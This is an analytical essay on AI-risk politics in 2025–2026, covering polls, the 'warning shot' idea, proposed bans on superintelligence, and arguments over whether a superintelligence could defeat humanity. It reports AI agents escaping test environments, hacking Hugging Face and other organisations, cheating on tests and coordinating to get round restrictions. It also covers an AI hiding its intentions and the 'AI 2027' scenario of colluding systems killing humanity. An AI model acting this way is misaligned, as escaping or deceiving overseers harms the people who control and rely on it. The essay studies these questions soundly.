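Poll results conflict even on which age groups are most worried about AI. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 41 percent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 percent of those 65 and older. In the ABC poll, people under 30 were the most likely to call AI bad for society, and the Associated Press poll also found more concern among the young. The polls used different questions and different kinds of samples, since Ipsos and NORC recruit their panels at random. The conflicting results are a good reason not to read much into small differences between polls, or into any single poll.

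### Salience before and after the summer of 2026

A person who tells a pollster that AI might end humanity may still vote on the price of food. The salience of AI, or how much it matters to people compared with other issues, has been much lower than agreement that it might be dangerous. Wilson cites a survey in which 72 percent of American adults worried little or not at all about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, who considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

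American voters gave AI a low but rising priority in the first half of 2026. That spring, Gizmodo reported that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in one voter poll but had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. In a poll that The Argument published by June, 6 percent of voters listed AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter thought AI could drive humanity extinct but did not rank it as important. That can be rational, since some of those voters may think extinction very unlikely or doubt that any candidate would prevent it.

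General opinion of AI was worsening at the same time. Semafor reported that in a 2026 Bentley University and Gallup survey, nearly four in ten Americans said AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier. Gallup (2026) notes that attitudes had improved over the previous two years, and that the change was greatest among young adults, who had become more sceptical about AI's effect on jobs and about businesses' use of it. A more hostile public may be more willing to listen to warnings about superintelligence, but these complaints are mostly about other issues.

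Salience probably kept rising after the summer. The strongest sign is the NBC exit poll from the November midterms, but its figure of more than half can't be compared directly with the earlier poll's 6 percent. Voters in the exit poll were responding to a prompt, while respondents to the earlier poll had to choose two issues from everything that mattered to them. A reliable comparison would need the same question asked before and after the summer, which these polls don't include.

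It is even harder to tell how much of any increase came from fear of superintelligence. In August, weeks after the news of the Hugging Face attack, most people in the Engagious focus groups had not heard of it. The exit poll's result also covers data centers, which had become an issue in several major races by October, mostly for more ordinary reasons. In the Data for Progress poll, around 85 percent of voters in the three states were concerned about AI companies and executives spending to influence the election, a concern at least as much about rich donors as about AI itself.

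## Whether warnings and near misses moved governments in 2025 and 2026

Many people who worry about superintelligence expect governments to do little until an AI system causes a serious accident. They call this a **warning shot**, an accident that falls short of catastrophe but persuades people that a far worse one is possible. The years 2025 and 2026 offer a rough test of this expectation. Scientists and politicians gave many warnings both before and after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

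### What makes an incident a warning shot

A warning shot resembles Birkland's focusing event, but whether an incident counts as one depends on what people conclude from it. A reader's comment under Elmore's *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025) quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, the catastrophe didn't happen that time, so people can cite the same incident as evidence that it was close or that the danger was overblown.

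Near misses can also make people less careful. Hot gas damaged the rubber seals on several space shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster of 1986. The shuttle returned safely each time, and NASA gradually came to treat the damage as acceptable.

In 2026 some advocates of halting AI development listed the conditions an incident would have to meet before it led to an effective response:

1. It is reasonably likely to happen at all.
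2. It comes while governments can still prevent the larger disaster.
3. It is visceral, so that people feel it.
4. It is sudden enough for people to notice a single moment instead of getting used to a slow change.
5. It surprises them, since an event they fully expected gives them no reason to change their minds.
6. They attribute it to AI.
7. It produces a backlash against further AI development.
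8. Somebody already has a workable policy to propose.

An epidemic that someone started with the help of AI would be visceral, but it probably would not be traced to AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and showing that a chatbot had helped would be even harder. Such an epidemic might not produce a backlash against AI either, because people would want AI to help find a vaccine.

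Cyberattacks show that an incident's technical seriousness may matter little. Hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, but hardly anyone outside the security profession remembers it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, and drivers in the southeastern United States queued for petrol.

The advocates concluded that perhaps no incident would meet all the conditions, so governments should act now. But the historical record suggests that some of the conditions are stricter than necessary. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress passed a law requiring tankers to have double hulls, even though the spill had not turned Americans against oil. Safety rules probably don't require a backlash against AI as a whole, though a ban on superintelligence may.

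### Whether governments need a disaster

Other campaigners think governments could act without an accident happening first, because superintelligence threatens politicians themselves. Ministers can survive most industrial disasters and may prefer to wait until public anger forces them to act, but human extinction would kill them too. These campaigners expect politicians to treat the danger like the threat of war with a rival power once they understand it, so they think their main task is to get politicians' attention.

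These campaigners correctly point out that governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one, but the precedent is not very encouraging. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on it. Roosevelt took the warning seriously, and the United States built the bomb. Politicians who come to believe that superintelligence would be enormously powerful may likewise decide that their country must have it first.

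A critic of this theory objects that most people don't hold beliefs of this kind for logical reasons, and that they change their minds when something visceral happens, learning much less from history or abstract predictions. The critic adds that the event need not be real, and that a vivid scenario, a film or even a video game might be enough. There is some precedent. In 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", but it is much less clear that the film changed his policy.

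Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, also opposes waiting for a disaster. She finds it callous to hope for one, and she doubts that one would help much, because people understand an event only if somebody has prepared them to. She imagines an AI system that controls machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power failure, another blames a software update, and relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people are debating whether doctors should have kept those patients alive.

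According to Elmore, an event works as a warning shot if people already know that it would confirm the danger, recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next. ChatGPT was a warning shot for her, although it harmed nobody. She knew enough linguistics to be astonished that a computer could talk like that, and within months she left her job to campaign. Her counterexample is an experiment in which Anthropic found one of its models behaving deceptively. AI safety researchers had long agreed that such a finding would be a reason to stop, but when it came they argued about whether it was exactly what they had meant.

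Elmore's hospital story is invented, and her best evidence is her own reaction, which was hardly typical. But the Engagious focus groups fit her account fairly well, since the Hugging Face attack made an impression on participants mostly after someone had explained it.

### What governments did before the summer of 2026

The public statements of 2023 came a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The March letter called for a pause, but none followed. The one-sentence statement on extinction came in May, and governments responded over the next few months. In October President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In November Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that mentioned the potential for "catastrophic" harm. Britain also set up what is now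 its AI Security Institute, which tests new models.

Nobody had died, so these governments were responding to warnings, to the surprise of ChatGPT, or to both. But much of the response was fragile. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The British institute has survived, but it has no statutory powers and depends on companies to cooperate.

Legislators also passed some binding rules without waiting for a serious accident. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. On 29 September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model will evade its developer's control. Both laws predate the incidents of 2026, and neither forbids anyone to build superintelligence.

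On the day Newsom signed the California law, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, introduced a federal bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme for advanced AI. Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which begins with the risks that "rapidly advancing" capabilities pose to national security, public safety, civil liberties and jobs. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) gives the penalty as at least $1 million per day of violation. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee and had not debated it by the following June.

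The October 2025 statement went much further, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence that would be lifted only with scientific consensus and strong public support. More than 100,000 people eventually signed it, and the early signatories ranged from Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, to Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist.

A week after the statement came out, a member of the House of Lords asked the British government what powers it was considering over superintelligent AI. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that there was considerable uncertainty about such systems but that the possibility of their development "must be taken seriously". She also said existing rules covered AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In January 2026 another peer urged ministers to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its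 development in Britain and push for an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

In March 2026 Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of new data centers until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. They said in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* that the pause was meant to "ensure the safety of humanity". The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) opens its findings with warnings of catastrophe from experts and industry leaders, so its formal justification came close to specifying a catastrophe. The bill went to the Commerce Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, according to Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

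The British proposal for a ban also came before the accidents. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, had published a draft by late May. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* says that a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, helped with the draft and that sympathetic lawmakers would soon introduce it. By early June Alex Sobel had proposed a separate amendment that would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems in an emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, he told the Telegraph that a superintelligence beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike.

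### The incidents and the second round of warnings

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face. Other companies then reported incidents of their own. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission, and a Meta model had hacked another company.

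The Hugging Face attack met some of the eight conditions well. Attribution was unusually easy because OpenAI said its own models had done it. The news was sudden and surprised most people who heard it. ControlAI had a bill ready. Nobody knows when a superintelligence might exist, so we can't know whether the attack came early enough.

The attack was weakest in visceral impact. It injured no one, and most people had never heard of the company the agents attacked. Politicians tried to compensate by quoting messages the agents had sent one another. Sanders's office chose one that read "We should obey collective", which sounds sinister whatever caused the agent to write it.

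The incidents also have a less alarming explanation. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner, not because they had deliberately escaped. Meta also blamed a configuration error. On this reading, the companies ran dangerous tests carelessly, and the remedy is better engineering. Jensen Huang similarly holds that companies can learn to prevent such incidents.

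This explanation is probably right about how Anthropic's and Meta's models got out. It explains less well why they then attacked real organisations, though a model instructed to break into test systems may mistake a real system for one of them. The explanation also fits OpenAI's case less well. Sobel wrote that the agents were looking for ways to cheat on their test, and Sanders's office said more than 1,000 of them had worked together to get round the company's restrictions. The AI Security Institute has published research on similar cheating, in which a model breaks a task's rules to complete it. Mondaq reports that such behaviour could become harder to detect as models become more capable.

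Even if carelessness explains all the incidents, they could still justify regulation, since governments regulate aviation and chemical plants largely because of ordinary failures. But careless testing is a reason for rules about testing. The incidents are a reason to ban superintelligence only for people who think the same problem would continue, and get much worse, in far more capable systems.

A second round of warnings came from inside the industry in September, the month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's models behave as intended, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" that companies should slow the growth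 of AI's capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that after these endorsements it was hard to dismiss calls for restraint as the worries of outsiders. That seems fair, but the three executives had endorsed slowing down, and none had agreed never to build a superintelligence.

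### Why the sponsors said they wanted a ban

Sobel announced his bill in late July in a PoliticsHome article, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. He began with the Hugging Face attack, which he called "an early warning shot". He argued that companies could not control a superintelligence and that it would threaten even the country that built it. He presented the bill to the House of Commons on 8 September.

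ControlAI published its bill in May, before the attack, so the attack can't be the reason it wrote the bill. The attack didn't persuade Sobel that the danger was real either, since he had already compared superintelligence to a nuclear strike. But it gave him a strong opening for his article and may have won him a larger audience. By mid-September, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

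The American ban has a similar history, though reports differ on its dates. Sanders almost certainly only announced the bill on 3 September, although MeriTalk says he introduced it then. His office's announcement that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the legislation "forthcoming". He and Greg Casar presented the text on 23 September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that afternoon that it still had no number, which Congress assigns when members formally introduce a bill. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* later gave the numbers as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

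On 3 September the sponsors relied heavily on the incidents to justify the legislation. Sanders said a frightening new story appeared nearly every day about companies losing control of their technology. His office listed the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and said the legislation "addresses these recent events". Casar gave the same reason in an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*.

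Twenty days later the emphasis had changed. A copy of the new announcement, Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, opens with Sanders calling AI an existential threat to humanity and mentions the incidents only further down. Coxon and Amodei had spoken out in the meantime, and Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes the bill in the context of Coxon's warning. The original announcement came before either man spoke out, so neither can have prompted it. Their warnings may have made it easier for a senator to talk about extinction, but the change might also reflect who wrote the text.

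Sanders had already cited the safety of humanity in March, so the incidents did not change his mind, but they may have made him bolder. In March he wanted to pause the construction of data centers, and in September he wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to demand one. It also notes that OpenAI released a new model, Astra, on the day he called for the ban, and that the company's president said Astra might qualify as AGI. Sanders could therefore have been responding to the technology's progress as much as to its accidents.

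The link between the incidents and narrower measures is clearer. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that earlier in September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, citing agents escaping from controlled environments. On 3 September Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency write standards for using AI agents safely. Common Dreams notes that the standards would be voluntary. Like the test ban treaty, these measures respond to a harm that people could name, in this case agents getting out of control.

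The table lists the main proposals in Britain and the US Congress in order.

| Date | Proposal | Main reason its sponsors gave | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Federal testing of advanced AI (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Rapidly advancing capabilities | No floor debate by June |
| March 2026 | Halt to new data centers (Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez) | Experts' warnings of catastrophe | Sent to committee |
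| By June 2026 | Emergency shutdown power in Britain (Sobel) | Cyberattacks and uncontrollable AI | Government rejected the idea |
| **July 2026** | **Hugging Face attack disclosed** | | |
| September 2026 | Voluntary standards for AI agents (Gottheimer and Lawler) | AI agents out of control | Introduced |
| September 2026 | British ban on superintelligence (Sobel) | The attack, and loss of control of a superintelligence | No government support |
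| September 2026 | American ban on superintelligence (Sanders and Casar) | The incidents at first, then existential risk | In committee |

### How the two governments replied

The British government told the 70 lawmakers that a ban was not the right approach, and it also rejected Sobel's emergency shutdown power. It was still considering the narrower measures that Figueiredo reported. But a month later, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described a government that could not agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should address.

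Parliament listed Sobel's bill for a second reading, which would be its first full debate, on 13 November. Mondaq did not expect the bill to get much further. It is a private member's bill, proposed by an individual MP without the government, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that such bills rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time. The House of Commons considers most of them on a few Fridays a year. If time runs out before the House reaches a bill, a single MP can block it by calling out "object".

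Sobel was also pursuing a more conventional route as chair of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which in September asked for a broad AI law and a single regulator. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee bases its case mostly on named harms, such as invasions of privacy, discrimination, and decisions that people can't effectively challenge. Regulators could test for many of these today. Such a law would presumably give superintelligence some attention, but Parliament could pass it without believing that superintelligence is dangerous.

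The Jakarta Post argues that the British debate matters because it has made AI safety a question of national security, and governments accept higher economic costs for security than for ordinary technology policy. Sobel evidently agrees, since he repeatedly used the phrase "national security" in his article. This framing may work in Britain, which has little prospect of building the first superintelligence, but in the United States security is also the main argument for developing AI faster.

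President Trump made that argument at the United Nations on 22 September, the day before Sanders and Casar presented their text. He said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", apparently meaning AI in general. He also said that the United States was well ahead of China and that he would encourage the technology rather than rein it in. A week later he signed the voluntary White House accord.

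The accord's timing fits a response to the summer's accidents and warnings, but it strengthened a voluntary policy that was already in place. In June, before the Hugging Face attack, Trump had signed an order that set up a voluntary process for companies to share new models with the government before release. The accord added internal controls and outside audits, which companies were just as free to refuse. By late September, the executives of several leading companies were asking for more oversight than Trump wanted to impose.

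The ban had other opponents. Republicans controlled Congress, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) noted that they had struggled to agree even on much weaker rules. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called a ban a "profound mistake" that would deny Americans medical breakthroughs and lower prices (ITIF, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and favours an enforceable deal with China, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously but said he preferred "a more measured approach". Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, who said the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe.

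Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause, a new regulator and a permanent ban. The result probably improves the bill's chances of a hearing. But bills lapse when a Congress ends, in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. If it passed, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

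Voters passed some binding measures that November. Landes cites a count of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centers, including about 33 restrictive ones that passed. Voters were mainly concerned about bills, noise and local services. Meanwhile, a ban based on loss of control stayed in committee. The comparison is uneven because a town gives up far less by refusing a data center than a country would by refusing superintelligence.

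### What one sequence of events can establish

Fear of a named outcome can prompt legislative proposals without a disaster, and can sometimes contribute to binding rules. Members of two national legislatures proposed to ban superintelligence, which did not yet exist, and ControlAI had written one of the proposals before any of the accidents. California and the European Union had passed weaker laws against catastrophic risks.

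The effect of the Hugging Face attack is much harder to determine, because we can't observe the same autumn without it. OpenAI would still have released Astra, the American elections would still have taken place, Britain would still have had a new prime minister, and Coxon might have resigned anyway. Any of these could have drawn attention to AI. The causes also interacted, since the attack may have influenced what Amodei and others said in September.

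ControlAI's list of supporters offers limited evidence on whether the attack moved parliamentarians. In December 2025 the organisation announced that more than 100 supported its call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, and by late July Sobel claimed more than 125. Most of them had therefore signed before the attack. The 70 who backed a ban in September supported a stricter measure, and there is no earlier count of support for the ban to compare with that number.

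Like Kennedy's speech on the test ban, the sponsors' explanations are only weak evidence of motive. Sobel and Sanders both led with the incidents soon after they happened. This suggests they thought an event would persuade more people than a prediction would, but it doesn't show that the incidents persuaded anyone.

The bills' lack of progress is even weaker evidence, because Congress enacts only a few percent of the bills its members introduce, and private members' bills in Britain fare little better. A bill to ban superintelligence would probably have stalled even if the fear behind it had been specific and widely shared, as the Senate's bill on children's online safety did in the House.

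Governments have also had very little time to respond. Congress needed about seventeen months to pass its oil pollution law after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and the test ban treaty came nine years after Castle Bravo. By November 2026, only four months had passed since the Hugging Face attack. A better test would be to track how legislators who had taken no position before July vote over the next few years, especially in countries that have no company close to building a superintelligence and would lose little from a ban.

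## Whether the catastrophe can be described, and whether it needs to be

Nobody can describe how a superintelligence would end human control in as much detail as politicians could describe the Hugging Face attack. Some of the people most worried about superintelligence think it is a mistake to ask for that detail, and they usually begin their argument with chess.

### The argument from chess

An amateur who sits down against a world champion can be nearly certain of losing, although he has no idea which moves will beat him. If he could predict the champion's moves, he could play them himself and would be just as good. Applied to superintelligence, the argument runs:

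1. A weaker player can know that a much stronger one will win without knowing how.
2. A superintelligence would be a much stronger player than humanity.
3. So people who can't say how it would defeat us may still have good reason to believe that it would.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked out the first premise in a 2008 essay, *Belief in Intelligence*. He imagined Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves, so he would guess the same next move for either of them. He would still expect Kasparov to win, and the game could prove him wrong. He also imagined a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He would be confident of reaching the airport even though he couldn't predict any of the turns.

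You can predict the result of a game without being able to predict the moves that determine it. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, explains how, using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and you know so little that you give each a 5 percent chance. If a program that picks one of the 20 at random replaced Deep Blue, your prediction of the next move would be the same, but you would expect to win instead of lose. A move that looks bad probably is bad if the random program made it, but if Deep Blue made it, you have probably missed something. The article's title refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a person of greatly amplified intelligence. An editor rejected it and told him that nobody could write it.

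Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give the fullest statement of the argument. They expect superintelligences to crush humanity as easily as chess programs beat the best human players. As Adler explains in his review of the book, they distinguish "hard calls" from "easy calls". A hard call depends on countless small details, like the path of one molecule in a glass of water. An easy call concerns the outcome, such as that an ice cube in the glass will melt or that the chess program Stockfish will beat you. They treat the steps by which an AI would kill people as a hard call and the deaths as an easy one. Their sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", defends this at length. According to the book's *Resources for Chapter 6*, the chapter also covers how an AI could threaten anyone while stuck inside a computer.

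Stuart Russell makes a version of the same argument when he remarks that chimpanzees couldn't list all the ways humans might wipe them out. His example is in one respect better than the chess one, because a chess player at least knows the rules. A chimpanzee could perhaps imagine an attack but not a logging permit, and chimpanzees are endangered largely because people clear their forests. Most of those people have nothing against chimpanzees. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, expects something similar from AI. He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that very smart AIs with strange goals would rearrange the world for their own purposes "and we die as a side effect", though he acknowledged that this might be too abstract an answer.

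### What the weaker player has to know

To make his prediction about Kasparov, Yudkowsky has to know what Kasparov is trying to do and believe that Kasparov can do it. In the airport example, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight and can find the way. A reader's comment under the essay adds that we trust Kasparov's ability because of his record against other masters.

A superintelligence would have no such record, and nobody knows what its goal would be, so even if it were certain to get whatever it wanted, we couldn't infer what would happen to us. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the familiar claim that almost any goal would lead an AI to gather resources and remove obstacles. They may be right, but the chess example doesn't support this claim, because a chess opponent is by definition trying to beat you. A sceptic can ask why a superintelligence would oppose us at all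 without asking how it would win.

The ice cube example has a similar weakness. Physicists know the ice will melt because they have a theory of heat tested for two centuries. Nobody has a comparable theory of what happens to a society that builds something smarter than itself. Lawfare's review of the book treats whether an AI revolt would succeed as one of three open questions that its authors "do not—and perhaps cannot—conclusively settle".

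The argument can hold without a direct track record. If a new chess program had beaten Stockfish in a hundred private games, it would be sensible to bet on it in its first game against a human. We make most predictions about new things by extrapolating from similar ones. But for superintelligence, the similar cases are games, exams and programming tasks, while the prediction is about a struggle for control of the physical world.

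### Playing with extra pieces

Humans and a newly built AI would not start with equal forces, as chess players do. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how much this matters by playing the chess engine Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. He puts his own rating at about 1100, roughly half that of a chess master, and Stockfish's at about 3550. The usual formula gives him less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning an even game.

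He won about nine games in ten against Stockfish when it played without its queen. He avoided serious blunders and traded pieces whenever he could, since each trade made his extra queen count for more. When he removed Stockfish's two bishops instead, he won about half the time, though he describes only four games. When he removed only a rook, he lost about 20 games before he drew one, and he needed about 30 more to win one.

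He concludes that intelligence can't overcome every material disadvantage. Humans who discovered a rogue AI early would have the world's armies, while the AI would still depend on electricity and computers that people control.

A later tournament, held in Jerusalem in November 2025, makes this less reassuring. Strong players faced a version of the chess program Leela adapted for handicap games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela started 31 games without a rook, won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, close to master level, and at least 90 minutes each to think, while Leela played at high speed in up to 12 games at once. It kept the positions so complicated that most opponents eventually overlooked something, and everyone who beat it played with at least 97 percent accuracy by the website's measure.

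The extra rook mattered, because with equal pieces these players would have had almost no chance of winning even once. But how large an advantage a person needs depends on how well the program plays when it is behind. Neither experiment can show what the equivalent of a queen would be in a conflict with a superintelligence, as titotal concedes.

One of his readers raised the more serious objection that in chess, both sides know a game has started. A superintelligence might hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, so people would never get to use their extra pieces. This is a good objection, but the AI would have to start hiding before it was very good at it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, did not stay hidden.

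### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, question the second premise in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. Humans today have far more power than their ancestors, mostly because of better technology rather than better brains. On this view, a very intelligent system need not be a powerful one, and people can decide how much power to give it.

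Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War but gained little political power from it. It adds that Franklin Roosevelt, who presumably knew less physics than Fermi, had no trouble staying in charge because only a government could pay to enrich uranium. These examples are helpful but limited, since Fermi was not trying to replace Roosevelt and was not vastly more intelligent than everyone else in the country.

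The reviewer also thinks intelligence can't replace experiments, which take time. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. But they also argue that AI systems and evolved creatures are too complex for anyone to predict in detail. If so, a superintelligence might have to grow its organisms and see what happens, as biologists do.

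Some things are unpredictable for any mind. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces, and nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than an atom's width. This limits long-range plans more than it limits control, because a good pinball player can watch the ball and use the flippers without calculating 12 bounces ahead.

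Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, stress that AI depends on people to mine the metals, make the chips and run the power stations. A superintelligence that killed them would soon stop working unless the whole supply chain had already been automated, which would take a long time and give people many chances to intervene. They also deny that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, some 370 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill about three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. But this example also supports Soares, since the plants did not intend any harm.

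Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, accepts that power matters and thinks AI systems could get it. In his Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined*, he argues that these systems might not need to be smarter than people. If companies ran enough copies of a system about as capable as a human, the copies could quickly rival humanity in numbers and resources. The systems' dependence on humans would protect us only while it lasted, and many companies would like to end it because automation saves money.

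Understanding AI raises another objection to the chess example. A person can get an even chance against a chess program by following the advice of a second copy, so the contest might be between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best. This would help a great deal if the advisers were loyal. But if companies had trained all the AIs by similar methods, whatever turned one against people might affect the others.

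Being smarter doesn't put anyone in control, which seriously weakens the second premise. This doesn't show that we would be safe, but it makes part of the dispute about how much control companies and governments will hand over to AI systems, which people can investigate now.

### Whether "it could happen" is informative

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, complained in 2023 that arguments about AI and extinction were vague and amounted to saying that extinction could happen. He said he couldn't prove that AI wouldn't wipe us out, any more than he could prove that radio signals from Earth wouldn't lead aliens to find us and do the same. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, told AFP that percentage estimates of doom were "absolutely unscientific".

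Ng's comparison to aliens is a little unfair, because we have no evidence that any exist, while several companies are trying to build a superintelligence. But he is right that "it could happen" rules nothing out, which means it can't help anyone choose.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by making a much stronger claim, that extinction would almost certainly follow. This could turn out to be false, but the only direct test would be to build a superintelligence, whereas Yudkowsky could check his belief about Kasparov by waiting for the end of the game. Weaker systems provide some indirect evidence, though Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that good behaviour in a weak system would last in a much stronger one. Even if that doubt is justified, people who treat bad behaviour as a warning and discount good behaviour will find it hard to learn that they are wrong.

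Dubber and Lazar (2025) object on more practical grounds in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They say that the usual arguments about losing control show only that a catastrophe is conceivable and don't help anyone decide what to do. They add that this vagueness encourages delay, because a reader may reasonably decide to wait for clearer signs.

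Supporters of the chess argument can reply that it does guide one decision. If you are sure to lose a game with everything at stake, you shouldn't play. This is a reasonable reply, and it explains why the argument appeals so much to people who want a ban. But an engineer or a hospital manager can't act on the argument, and it can't help anyone recognise that a conflict with a superintelligence has begun.

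### Published scenarios

Several groups have tried to describe how a catastrophe might happen. The best-known attempt is "AI 2027", which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In their story, a fictional American company uses AI agents to speed up its own research until, late in 2027, it has a system that secretly works towards its own goals. The story then has two endings. In one, the company slows down and keeps control, although a small committee ends up with enormous power. In the other, it races against China, and governments hand over more and more work to AI systems that seem helpful. The American and Chinese systems make a secret deal, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with biological weapons.

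Many people read "AI 2027", including the American vice president, JD Vance. Much of the criticism concerned the statistical model behind the dates, though the authors had said from the start that their median estimates were somewhat later than 2027. This criticism doesn't affect the main idea, because a catastrophe in 2035 would be just as bad. The story's main contribution is its answer to the objection about power. In the story, people give AI systems factories and weapons because the systems are useful and a rival country is doing the same, so the systems don't need to seize them.

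The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government, published a study in May 2025 of how AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explained in Scientific American that his team set out to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or changes to the climate, but did not consider whether it would try.

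They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, it could not hit everyone or contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. They considered disease more dangerous. A germ that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of germs might kill nearly everyone it reached. It would be hard to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, but an AI that secretly arranged the production of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

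The team started as sceptics and found two routes to extinction they couldn't rule out, but they thought both would be extremely difficult. According to extracts in The Sociable, they also wrote that extinction would not be plausible in any of the three cases unless someone deliberately tried to cause it, though a capable adversary might combine several methods.

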